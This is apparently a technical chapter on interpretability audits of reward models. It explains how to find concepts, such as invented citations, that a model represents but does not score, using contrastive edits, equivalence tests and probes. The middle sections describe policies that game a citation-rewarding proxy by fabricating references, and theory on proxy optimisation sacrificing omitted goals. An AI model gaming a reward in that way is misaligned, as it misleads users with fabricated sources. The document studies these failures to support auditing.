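# Interpretability audits of reward models: finding concepts that never affect the score

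## What a reward model is and how a concept can fail to affect its score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment because people cannot grade the huge number of responses a language model produces during training. They collect a smaller set of human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model (called the "policy" at this stage) to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

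In an interpretability audit, an auditor examines the inside of a reward model to find which concepts it represents and which of those affect its score. Most published work is about the concepts that affect the score most. Fewer researchers have looked for concepts that the model represents but that never change the score, or for concepts that it doesn't represent.

### From language model to score

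Developers start from a pretrained language model. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and its last step turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To get a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers remove that last step and put a linear projection in its place. The projection is usually a single weight vector w, the reward head:

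r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, b a constant, and h(x, y) the final hidden state at the last token. The network also computes an output at every other token, but the standard recipe discards those outputs, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Information can therefore affect the score only if it reaches the last token.

Some developers train the whole network on preference data, and others train only the head. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the language model and trains a small head, with about a million parameters, on 8,000 preference pairs. The hidden states are therefore the language model's own, with everything it learned in pretraining, and the head determines how much of that affects the score.

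A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Call them y⁺ (preferred) and y⁻ (rejected). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns their scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

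loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses tie, and it approaches zero as the preferred one pulls ahead.

The predicted probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Anything that adds equally to both responses in a pair also has no effect. Suppose two answers score 3.1 and 1.7. The gap is 1.4, the predicted probability is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. Now suppose both answers contain an invented citation, which lowers each score by two points. The scores fall to 1.1 and −0.3, but the gap is still 1.4 and the loss is still 0.22. If g is the shared contribution and a and b are the rest of each score, then (g + a) − (g + b) = a − b for any g.

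The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward head is −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h⁺ − h⁻), where Δ is the score gap and h⁺ and h⁻ are the two final hidden states. If a concept contributes equally to both hidden states, it cancels in h⁺ − h⁻, and the pair does not change the head's weights in that concept's direction. Those weights keep their initial values rather than going to zero, unless a correlated concept moves them, so a concept that never varied within a training pair can still shift the raw score. An auditor therefore does better to compare responses to the same prompt than to interpret a score's absolute level. Many policy-training methods also score responses relative to others for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average score from each response's score (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026, *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*).

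What a reward model can learn from the pairs also depends on who labelled them. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from search-equipped models, found that users rewarded citations irrelevant to the claim almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, preferred correctly attributed citations. Citing a source that doesn't exist is a different fault from citing one that doesn't support the claim, but people who never open the source will miss both, so a reward model fitted to their votes gets little training signal about either.

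### Used, disregarded and absent concepts

Invented citations, which are references to papers or court cases that do not exist, make a good running example because they are common and hard to spot from the text alone. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available language models. Among models that had gone through post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with an invented one from 34% to 74%.

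A reward model that scores such answers can stand in three relations to the concept "this citation is invented".

A reward model uses a concept if it represents the concept and changing the concept changes the score. For example, if a model uses the concept of a fake reference, then when a real reference is replaced with an invented one and everything else is kept fixed, the score drops because the reference is fake.

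A concept is disregarded if an auditor can read it from the hidden states better than fair baselines can, but changing it moves the score by no more than a stated margin on stated inputs. A finding must include both the margin and the inputs, as in "no effect above 0.1 points on 500 medical answers."

A concept is absent if the model does not represent it in any form the auditor's methods could read. For example, a small reward model may not represent whether an obscure paper exists, in which case real and fake references look alike at every layer.

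There is decent evidence that some concepts fall in the middle class. Naboulsi trained a probe, a small classifier, on 4,587 citations written by one 8-billion-parameter assistant model. The probe used the model's hidden states at each citation's own tokens to tell real citations from fabricated ones. On citations from unseen questions it reached an AUROC of 0.886 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), against 0.522 for a baseline built on question difficulty. A probe trained on general true and false statements failed on the same citations, with an AUROC of 0.434. The model was a policy processing its own text, whereas a reward model processes text written by others. But developers build reward models out of language models like this one, so it is plausible that reward models retain some of the information.

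Li and colleagues show examples in which a reward model scores two opposite responses similarly, or even in the wrong order, although its hidden states clearly separate them. They then used distances between hidden states to adjust the scores during policy training, which raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, by up to 6.3 points over using the scores alone. When they shuffled the hidden states among responses, results were worse than with the scores alone, so the hidden states held preference information that the score had lost. The amount lost probably varies between models, since the distance between two responses' hidden states correlated with their score gap at 0.87 in one reward model and 0.71 in another. These correlations also mean that much of the variation in hidden states does show up in the score.

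Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about this inference in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### Four ways to leave the score unchanged

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model whose score is a sum over features, r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active on the text and wᵢ is its weight. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Ordinary reward models don't lay out their scores this way, but the sum helps show where a concept can fail to affect the score.

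A concept may fail to affect the score because the reward head gives it zero weight or because the information never reaches the head. Naboulsi's probe worked at the citation's own tokens in a middle layer, but the reward head takes only the last token's final hidden state. If the layers in between carry forward that the answer has four references but not that one of them is fake, the information about the fake reference doesn't reach the reward head.

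Effects can cancel within a single response, as well as between two responses in the loss. An invented citation might add 0.4 points because the answer looks better sourced and subtract 0.4 because the reference looks wrong. Opposed effects like these appear in data on judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 human comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions, and the verdicts of four language models acting as judges. For Skywork-Critic, the one judge trained as a reward model (it outputs a verdict in text, not a score), one standard deviation more source diversity went with a 7.0-point higher chance of winning, and one standard deviation more citations with a 12.8-point lower chance. Adding a reference to a new source usually raises both quantities. These are correlations, but an auditor who inserts one extra citation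 and sees no change in the score could be seeing two real effects that cancel, and they may not cancel in an answer with a longer reference list.

A concept may matter only in contexts that nobody tested, so that zᵢ in the sum is zero on every text the auditor tried. A reward model could penalise invented case law in legal memos but not invented papers in a chat about history. The kind of edit also matters. Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of 169 answer pairs and left the answers themselves alone. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the judge. Swapping web addresses between references lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was statistically significant for two of the four judges. If an auditor had tried only the address swap, the other two judges would have appeared not to respond to faulty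 references.

An auditor could also wrongly conclude that a concept affects the score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models had more trouble catching factual errors that arose naturally than errors a language model was told to make. Tests with planted errors could therefore mislead an auditor when naturally occurring errors barely change the score.

Lastly, stronger cues can outweigh a concept, leaving its term zᵢwᵢ tiny beside the others but not zero. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, if many preferred responses share a high level of detail or a polite tone, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weight of those cues everywhere, including where they are irrelevant. Subtler concepts then become harder to learn, because the gradient's factor 1 − σ(Δ) falls from 0.5 when two responses tie to 0.018 when the gap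 reaches four points. A pair that detail and tone have already separated by four points therefore contributes about one twenty-eighth as much to learning those concepts as a tied pair does.

Citation count looks strong enough to swamp another concept. Naboulsi fitted a simple preference model to four surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works exist. It ranked the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of held-out pairs, mostly because that answer cited more. A swamped concept still changes the score, so whether it counts as disregarded depends on the stated margin. If an invented citation lowers the score by 0.05 points and two sampled answers typically differ by three, it will almost never change which answer scores higher.

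### Why omitted concepts matter

Concepts that leave the score unchanged would be harmless if policy training left them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which it does not. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and an optimiser pursues a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J < L. They assume the following:

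- The person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits the possible states s, and C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so at the limit more of one thing costs some of another.
- Every attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers, and the optimiser pushes it all the way to its highest attainable value (or without limit, if there is no highest value).

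If the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one were above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, and using that on a covered attribute would give a possible state with a higher proxy value, so the process would not have settled. This holds even if the proxy does not penalise the omitted attribute, as long as the attribute uses some of a resource that could raise the proxy value elsewhere.

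Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this end state need not be bad overall, and give a further theorem on when it is. The theorem requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact for every u). Under that condition, full optimisation brings the person's utility to or below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

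For a reward model, the covered attributes correspond roughly to used concepts, and the omitted ones to disregarded and absent concepts. Scarcity seems realistic for citations, since a policy that leaves out a reference it cannot confirm makes its answer look less well sourced. Full optimisation is less realistic, because developers usually penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point. Scores also do not rise steadily with every concept they depend on, and an omitted concept can survive if it tends to occur with a scored one. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion for reward models, that training on the score gives the policy no direct incentive to preserve a disregarded concept and pushes it to sacrifice that concept wherever it competes with something that raises the score.

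The citation studies are compatible with this but do not prove it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning policy trained on a reward that encouraged citations went from 0.056 to 0.609 recognisable citations per answer. Some of the case names resembled garbled landmarks, such as *Bowers v. Hardy* for the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and every one passed the structural check. The extraction tool had cut some names short, so each must be looked up before it can be called invented. In Naboulsi's study, estimated fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. But most of the rise had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and uses no reward model. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

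Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies include revising the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. This requires knowing which attributes the proxy is missing, which is the practical reason for an audit.

### From three tests to a verdict

The auditor edits the text and measures how the score changes, tries to read the concept from the model's hidden states, and changes the concept inside the model while it runs. The third test requires a concept that can be read from the hidden states, so the auditor skips it when the reading fails. Each "no" below applies only within the stated margin and to the stated inputs.

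| Do text edits move the score? | Can the concept be read from hidden states? | Does changing it inside the model move the score? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Used |
| No | Yes | No | Disregarded |
| No | No | Not testable | Absent, as far as these methods reach |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not disregarded: look for cancelling effects or untested contexts |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unresolved: the edit changed something else as well, or the internal change missed the form the model uses |
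| Yes | No | Not testable | Unresolved: the score follows a side effect of the edit, or the reading method is too weak |

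## Choosing concepts and measuring whether the score responds to them

An auditor can start without access to a reward model's internals, as long as they can submit text and read the score. The auditor picks a concept, builds contrastive pairs (texts that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible), and measures how much the score differs between the two texts in each pair.

### Where the concepts come from

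The natural concepts to test first are those in the designers' stated aims. If a developer's guidelines tell raters to mark down invented references, the score should depend on whether a reference exists, and a finding that it doesn't is worth reporting. But a list drawn from stated aims leaves out any concept that nobody thought to write down.

Raters' explanations can suggest more concepts. Some preference datasets include a sentence or two from raters on why they preferred a response. These notes are often vague, and people are not good at reporting what swayed them. Raters also explain a choice by what they noticed, so their notes will rarely mention the concepts they overlooked, which a reward model is likely to disregard and this kind of audit is meant to find.

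Automatic discovery starts from the responses, with no list at all. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied it to seven preference datasets, including votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, upvotes on Reddit comments, and HH-RLHF, an early set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. Their method has four steps:

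1. Convert both responses in a pair into text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers from a general-purpose OpenAI model, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, and on average four are active for a given pair. A positive activation means that response A has more of the concept, and a negative one that response B does.
3. Have a language model read five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describe what distinguishes the responses, for instance "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the feature stays only if those judgments correlate significantly with its activations.
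4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the feature.

The regression in the last step is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and βⱼ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice once length is accounted for.

Movva and colleagues used all the features together to predict raters' choices, with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance). A reward model that they fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. About four active features per pair therefore recover roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. That is a lot for such a short description, but the other third comes from differences that the features miss. The responses may still have differed in concepts that are not among the 32.

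Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes raters' written explanations of their choices, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore overlap with raters' stated reasons, although the one-in-three match rate for random features suggests that the matching was lenient.

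The team also compared its sparse autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs and then clusters and ranks them. The comparison used each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from the sparse autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI predicted choices significantly. Inverse Constitutional AI did not reveal that LMArena voters favoured unsafe answers or Markdown formatting. Its principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and an auditor would struggle to turn them into a clean edit.

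### Concepts that never varied and concepts that raters ignored

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a preference dataset's measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that differ between the two responses in a pair, and expressed preferences are those that also predict which response the rater chose. If the two responses in every pair express the same values, whether secular or traditional, the raters' choices cannot show which values they prefer, however many people label the dataset.

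What a dataset can measure depends largely on how its developers generate the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and these responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ in topic and content while the style stays fairly constant. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would therefore have few comparisons between answering and refusing to learn from.

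The distinction suggests two explanations for why a score doesn't respond to a concept. The first is that the concept may have varied between responses without affecting raters' choices. In Community Alignment, for example, some answers said that the right choice depended on the user's circumstances, and others made a definite recommendation. This feature occurred in 12% of the data and changed the win rate by about one percentage point. A reward model that put a large weight on it would have predicted raters' choices less accurately, so training should have pushed the weight towards zero.

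Alternatively, the two responses in each training pair may never have differed in the concept. Its effect on the score then cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the preference labels contain no information about it.

The remedies also differ. If a concept never varied across the labeled responses, the developer needs new responses that differ in it, because more labels on the same responses won't help. If raters ignored the concept, the developer needs different raters, better instructions, or tools that make the concept visible, such as a button that looks up each reference.

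An average effect near zero can come from opposing preferences that cancel out, rather than from indifference. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If the split had been more even, the average would have been close to zero even though most raters cared about the format. Preferences can also cancel out across datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on a mix of these datasets may learn to be nearly neutral about jokes.

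These results describe the data and are only indirect evidence about the inside of a reward model. The embeddings come from an unrelated model, and the regression finds correlations with raters' choices, not causes. One experiment does show that a feature found in the data affected what a reward model's score responded to. LMArena voters tended to reject refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. A reward model trained on their votes preferred the safe response on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%.

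The method would probably miss invented citations. In the 2026 conference version, Movva and colleagues say they left out objective questions partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct. A fake reference and a real one in the same format would have nearly identical embeddings. Discovery is good at finding differences of style, tone and topic that no designer thought of, but an auditor looking for concepts that don't affect the score still has to start from the stated aims, because the most important concepts may be ones that raters can't detect and embeddings don't encode.

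### Building contrastive pairs

A short program can build the contrastive pairs for some concepts. For example, to test whether a score responds to invented references, the program can take answers with real references and replace one reference in each with an invented one that has the same position, format, length, year and apparent prestige.

The auditor should also make a placebo edit, which replaces the same reference with a different real one. Any replacement may change the score a little, for example if the new title fits the sentence less well. The effect of the concept is the score change from the edit being tested minus the score change from the placebo.

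Most concepts are harder to isolate. Nobody can write a rule that makes an answer less confident and changes nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper, treats exact counterfactual texts as unattainable and uses approximations instead. A language model rewrites a response to change one attribute and tries to keep the others the same. It doesn't always succeed, and the unintended changes can affect the score more than the intended one does.

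In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem and proposed a correction. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with the other kind of letter and to change nothing else, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6 with its typos, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the whole difference comes from spelling.

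Their correction is to rewrite twice. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives response y the concept and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it. For a response that has the concept to begin with, the estimate is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

Both texts in this comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling. In the example, the review rewritten back to its original opening also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. Across all reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

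Reber and colleagues were mainly worried about false effects. An auditor looking for disregarded concepts has to worry equally about real effects that are hidden. For example, if a rewriter inserts an overconfident claim, which lowers the score by 0.5 points, and also tidies the prose, which raises it by 0.5, the score doesn't move and the concept looks disregarded. The double rewrite removes this error as well if the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the concept. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter shortens an answer whenever it makes it less accurate and lengthens it whenever it makes it more accurate. The auditor should therefore compare length, spelling and formatting across the two rewritten texts, and read a sample of them.

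Adding a concept to responses that lack it may change the score by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it, and Reber and colleagues report the two averages separately. For example, adding a fake reference to a good answer might lower its score, while removing one from a bad answer might not change the score.

Length needs particular care because it changes with almost everything else. On several widely used reward models, comparing the scores of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did, so part of reward models' known preference for long answers may come from other ways in which long answers differ. An auditor can keep each edited response within a few words of the original's length, include the word-count difference in the regression as Movva and colleagues did, or test each concept in several styles, as the benchmark *RM-Bench*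 (2024) does. *RM-Bench* uses the same language model to write the preferred and the rejected response, and also includes versions of both with controlled style.

The chat portion of that benchmark is close to a set of contrastive pairs for factual error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers took a good answer from GPT-4o and inserted factual errors to create the rejected one. The caution from RewardBench 2 about planted errors therefore applies here.

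### Deleting the question and swapping it

The auditor can edit the prompt as well as the response. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four reward models for mathematics. The models were trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so the score estimates the probability that a solution is right. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 solutions, scored them, altered the input, scored them again and recorded the absolute change in score.

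Deleting the entire question generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution. Replacing the question with a different one, or replacing its numbers with random ones, changed the scores more than deleting the question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the random numbers had the largest effect of the three changes to the question.

They also tested how this affects selection, where a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of picks that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

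| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution intact | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Second half of solution deleted | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question replaced with another | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Choosing with the intact input gained 2.1 points with the Skywork model and 10.4 points with the Llama model. Deleting the question reduced the Skywork model's gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth, and the Llama model's by 3.0 points. Replacing the question with a different one eliminated the Llama model's gain.

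Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution on its internal consistency and depend little on understanding the problem. The deletion results fit that conclusion, but the swap results show that the question does affect the score when it contradicts the solution. The difference likely arises because a worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the question and states what it is solving for. Deleting the question therefore removes little information and leaves nothing for the solution to conflict with.

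An auditor who tried only deletion might have listed "the solution answers this question" as a disregarded concept, which would have been badly wrong for the Llama model. Similarly, deleting a citation tests whether the score responds to having references, but the auditor has to replace a real reference with an invented one to test whether the score responds to references being real. The mathematics results come from models trained on correctness, so they may not apply to reward models trained on general preferences, but the difference between removing information and contradicting it applies to any text edit.

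### Why a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set of edit tests on reward models, covering 26 models and ten kinds of edit. Five edits change the prompt by adding quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or combining translation with added structure.

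For each preference pair, they computed M, the model's Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after the edit. The effect size is the average drop in M divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To get a p-value, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. This test doesn't assume that the drops are normally distributed, and often they weren't.

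On the chat questions of RM-Bench, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did the same for 20. These drops seem to matter for training. Zang and colleagues trained policies with ten of the reward models, under clean and perturbed conditions. The larger the drop in a reward model's confidence, the worse the perturbed policy did against the clean one (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the outcome (−0.26).

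Quotation marks around the prompt significantly lowered confidence in only two models. The study doesn't show that they had no effect on the other 24.

A small sample can hide a real effect. *Patterning in Practice* notes that the chat portion of RM-Bench has 129 prompts. With one pair per prompt, the standard error of an effect size is about 1/√129, or 0.09. One of the 24 models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an effect of 0.131, which is not significant. But its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.28, and the upper end is as large as many of the effects the study flags. If the true effect were 0.2, a test of this size would miss it roughly a quarter of the time.

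The test also detects effects in only one direction. Zang and colleagues wanted to find harmful drops in confidence, and they explain in an appendix that for this purpose a rise in confidence and no change lead to the same decision. An audit for disregarded concepts has to distinguish the two, because a rise shows that the model responds to the concept. Adding Markdown structure to the responses raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an effect of −0.489. The model responds strongly to this edit, but the results list the effect as not significant, even though with 129 pairs it is more than five standard errors from zero.

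Confidence (M) is also a poor measure of whether the score responds at all. It doesn't change when an edit shifts both responses' scores equally, and it changes little when the gap between the scores is large. Shrinking the gap from 4 points to 3 lowers confidence only from 0.98 to 0.95, whereas a one-point change between closely matched responses can move it by about 0.24. An auditor should record the change in each edited response's raw score and use confidence only as a supplement.

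### Testing for the absence of an effect

To claim that a reward model disregards a concept, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor assumes that the concept's effect on the score is at least as large as some margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller, whereas in an ordinary test the auditor would assume no effect and look for evidence of one.

For each of n contrastive pairs, let dᵢ be the score of the edited response minus the score of the original. Let d̄ be the mean of these differences, s their standard deviation, and δ the margin. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tries to reject the claim that the true mean is δ or more, and the other the claim that it is −δ or less. If both succeed, the concept has no effect larger than δ on inputs like these. The procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval

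d̄ ± 1.645 · s/√n

lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 2 score units and the auditor has 200 pairs. The standard error is 2/√200 = 0.141, so the interval extends 0.23 on either side of the mean. With a margin of 0.5, the test succeeds whenever the observed mean is within 0.27 of zero, which happens about 94% of the time if the concept has no effect. With a margin of 0.2, the test can never succeed, because the interval extends past the margin even when the observed mean is zero.

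The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of success, when the true effect is zero, is

n = (s · (1.645 + 1.282) / δ)²

where 1.282 comes from requiring both one-sided tests to succeed together 80% of the time. For s = 2 and δ = 0.2 this gives 856, or about 860 pairs. If the concept has a small real effect of 0.1, still well inside the margin, the auditor needs nearly 2,500. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between testing many concepts loosely and a few of them tightly.

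The three invented results below, all with a standard deviation of 2, show how far the two kinds of test can disagree.

| Pairs | Mean change in score | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Within 0.5? | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.70 | 0.13 | −1.47 to 0.07 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 200 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.28 to 0.18 | Yes | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |

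It would be a mistake to call the concept disregarded because the first result is not significant, since the data are compatible with a penalty of more than a point. The last result shows a significant response, but one so small that the concept counts as disregarded at either margin.

The auditor should fix the margin before seeing the results and justify it, because almost any concept counts as disregarded if the margin is wide enough. The Bradley–Terry formula helps by converting score differences into predicted preferences. When two responses tie, adding 0.5 points to one raises the predicted preference for it from 50% to 62%, and adding 0.2 points raises it to 55%. A margin of 0.5 is therefore rather wide for a concept that ought to matter. Reward models also score on different scales, so the same margin can be strict for one model and lax for another. Dividing the margin by the model's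 typical score gap between two sampled answers to the same prompt makes margins comparable.

The formula counts independent pairs. Four edits to each of 50 answers don't make 200 independent pairs, because edits to the same answer tend to have correlated effects on the score. An auditor who tests 32 concepts, each at the 5% level, should also expect one or two false verdicts of "disregarded" if all the true effects are right at the margin. Zang and colleagues control the share of false alarms across their ten edits with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. This kind of correction also works on the p-values of equivalence tests.

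### Opposite effects that average to zero

An equivalence test checks the mean effect, which can be zero even when none of the individual effects are. Suppose an invented reference lowers the score by one point in legal memos, where the reward model has learned to penalize such references, and raises it by one point in casual answers about history, where the model rewards any reference. The auditor tests 100 pairs of each. The mean change over all 200 pairs is about zero. The standard deviation is about 2.24, up slightly from 2 before, and the 90% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.26. The concept passes at a margin of 0.5, although its effect in each context is twice that.

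*Reward Auditor* found that adding a random web link to the prompt lowered one model's confidence on chat questions by 0.466 standard deviations and raised it on mathematics questions by 0.118. The model was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. RM-Bench has 529 mathematics prompts and 129 chat prompts, and with those weights the two effects average to almost zero, though this is only a rough calculation because each effect is in units of its own standard deviation. An auditor who pooled the two sets would have found no response to the link, even though it clearly lowers the model's confidence on chat questions.

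The auditor should therefore choose the contexts in advance and run a separate equivalence test in each. This requires more pairs. At a margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, each context needs about 137 pairs for an 80% chance of success, so the 100 pairs per context in the example would have been too few. The auditor can use the preference data to help decide which contexts to separate. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, apparently because sustainability had little to do with what users were asking. A reward model trained on those labels might penalise the topic everywhere or only where it is irrelevant. To find out which, the auditor needs some prompts where the topic is relevant and some where it isn't.

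No list of contexts is complete, so it helps to look at the individual score differences as well as their mean. If a concept raises the score in some texts and lowers it in others, its edits should produce a wider spread of changes than the placebo edits do. This check is weak in small samples. For example, with 200 pairs of each kind, an auditor could not reliably tell a standard deviation of 2.24 from one of 2. Reading the twenty or so pairs with the largest changes in each direction is often more useful. If most of the drops come from legal memos, say, the auditor has found a context to test separately on fresh pairs.

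## Testing whether the model represents the concept

Suppose an auditor has replaced real references with invented ones in several hundred answers, and the equivalence test shows that the score stays within the margin. The model may represent the concept without using it in the score, or it may not represent the concept at all. More text edits won't show which, because the score would stay within the margin either way. To find out, the auditor needs a probe that predicts from the model's hidden states whether a reference is invented.

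### Training the probe

The auditor first decides which hidden states to read. A probe may find a concept in states that aren't input to the reward head, as Naboulsi's did, so it makes sense to save the states at the ends of the citation and the response, at every third or fourth layer. If a probe succeeds at the end of the citation but fails at the end of the response, the information probably doesn't reach the head.

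*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), which scores responses from the hidden states of a frozen language model, includes a formula for what the extra positions add. Let Y be the label, E the state at the end of the text, and M a summary of the states at the answer's tokens. Then

I(Y; E, M) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; M | E)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The last term is what the answer's tokens reveal about Y beyond what the end of the text reveals. It is never negative, so reading more positions cannot lose information, although it gives the probe more numbers to overfit.

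Middle-to-late layers are a reasonable place to start looking for the concept. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the difference between correct and incorrect answers could be read best between 56% and 70% of the way through the layers. Other concepts may be easier to read in other layers, so the auditor still has to try many. The auditor should choose among them using a separate validation set, because the best of 32 layers on the test set will look good partly by luck.

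Next, the auditor runs both texts of each contrastive pair through the reward model and saves the states, labelled 1 for an invented reference and 0 for a real one. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, each state has 4,096 numbers. The auditor can instead probe the difference between the two states of a pair. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does this for preferred and rejected responses, entering each difference once with label 1 and once with its sign flipped and label 0. Subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, such as the question and the topic. It also makes the task easier, because the probe only has to identify which of two references is invented.

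The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

P(invented | h) = σ(v · h + c)

The auditor rescales each of the 4,096 numbers to have mean zero and variance one on the training texts, then fits the weights v and the constant c by minimising the average prediction loss plus λ‖v‖², a penalty that discourages large weights. The auditor chooses λ using the validation set.

The test texts should come from topics that are not in the probe's training data. Both members of a pair must be on the same side of the train/test split, and so must all references to the same author or work. Otherwise the probe can recognise a made-up name from its training data.

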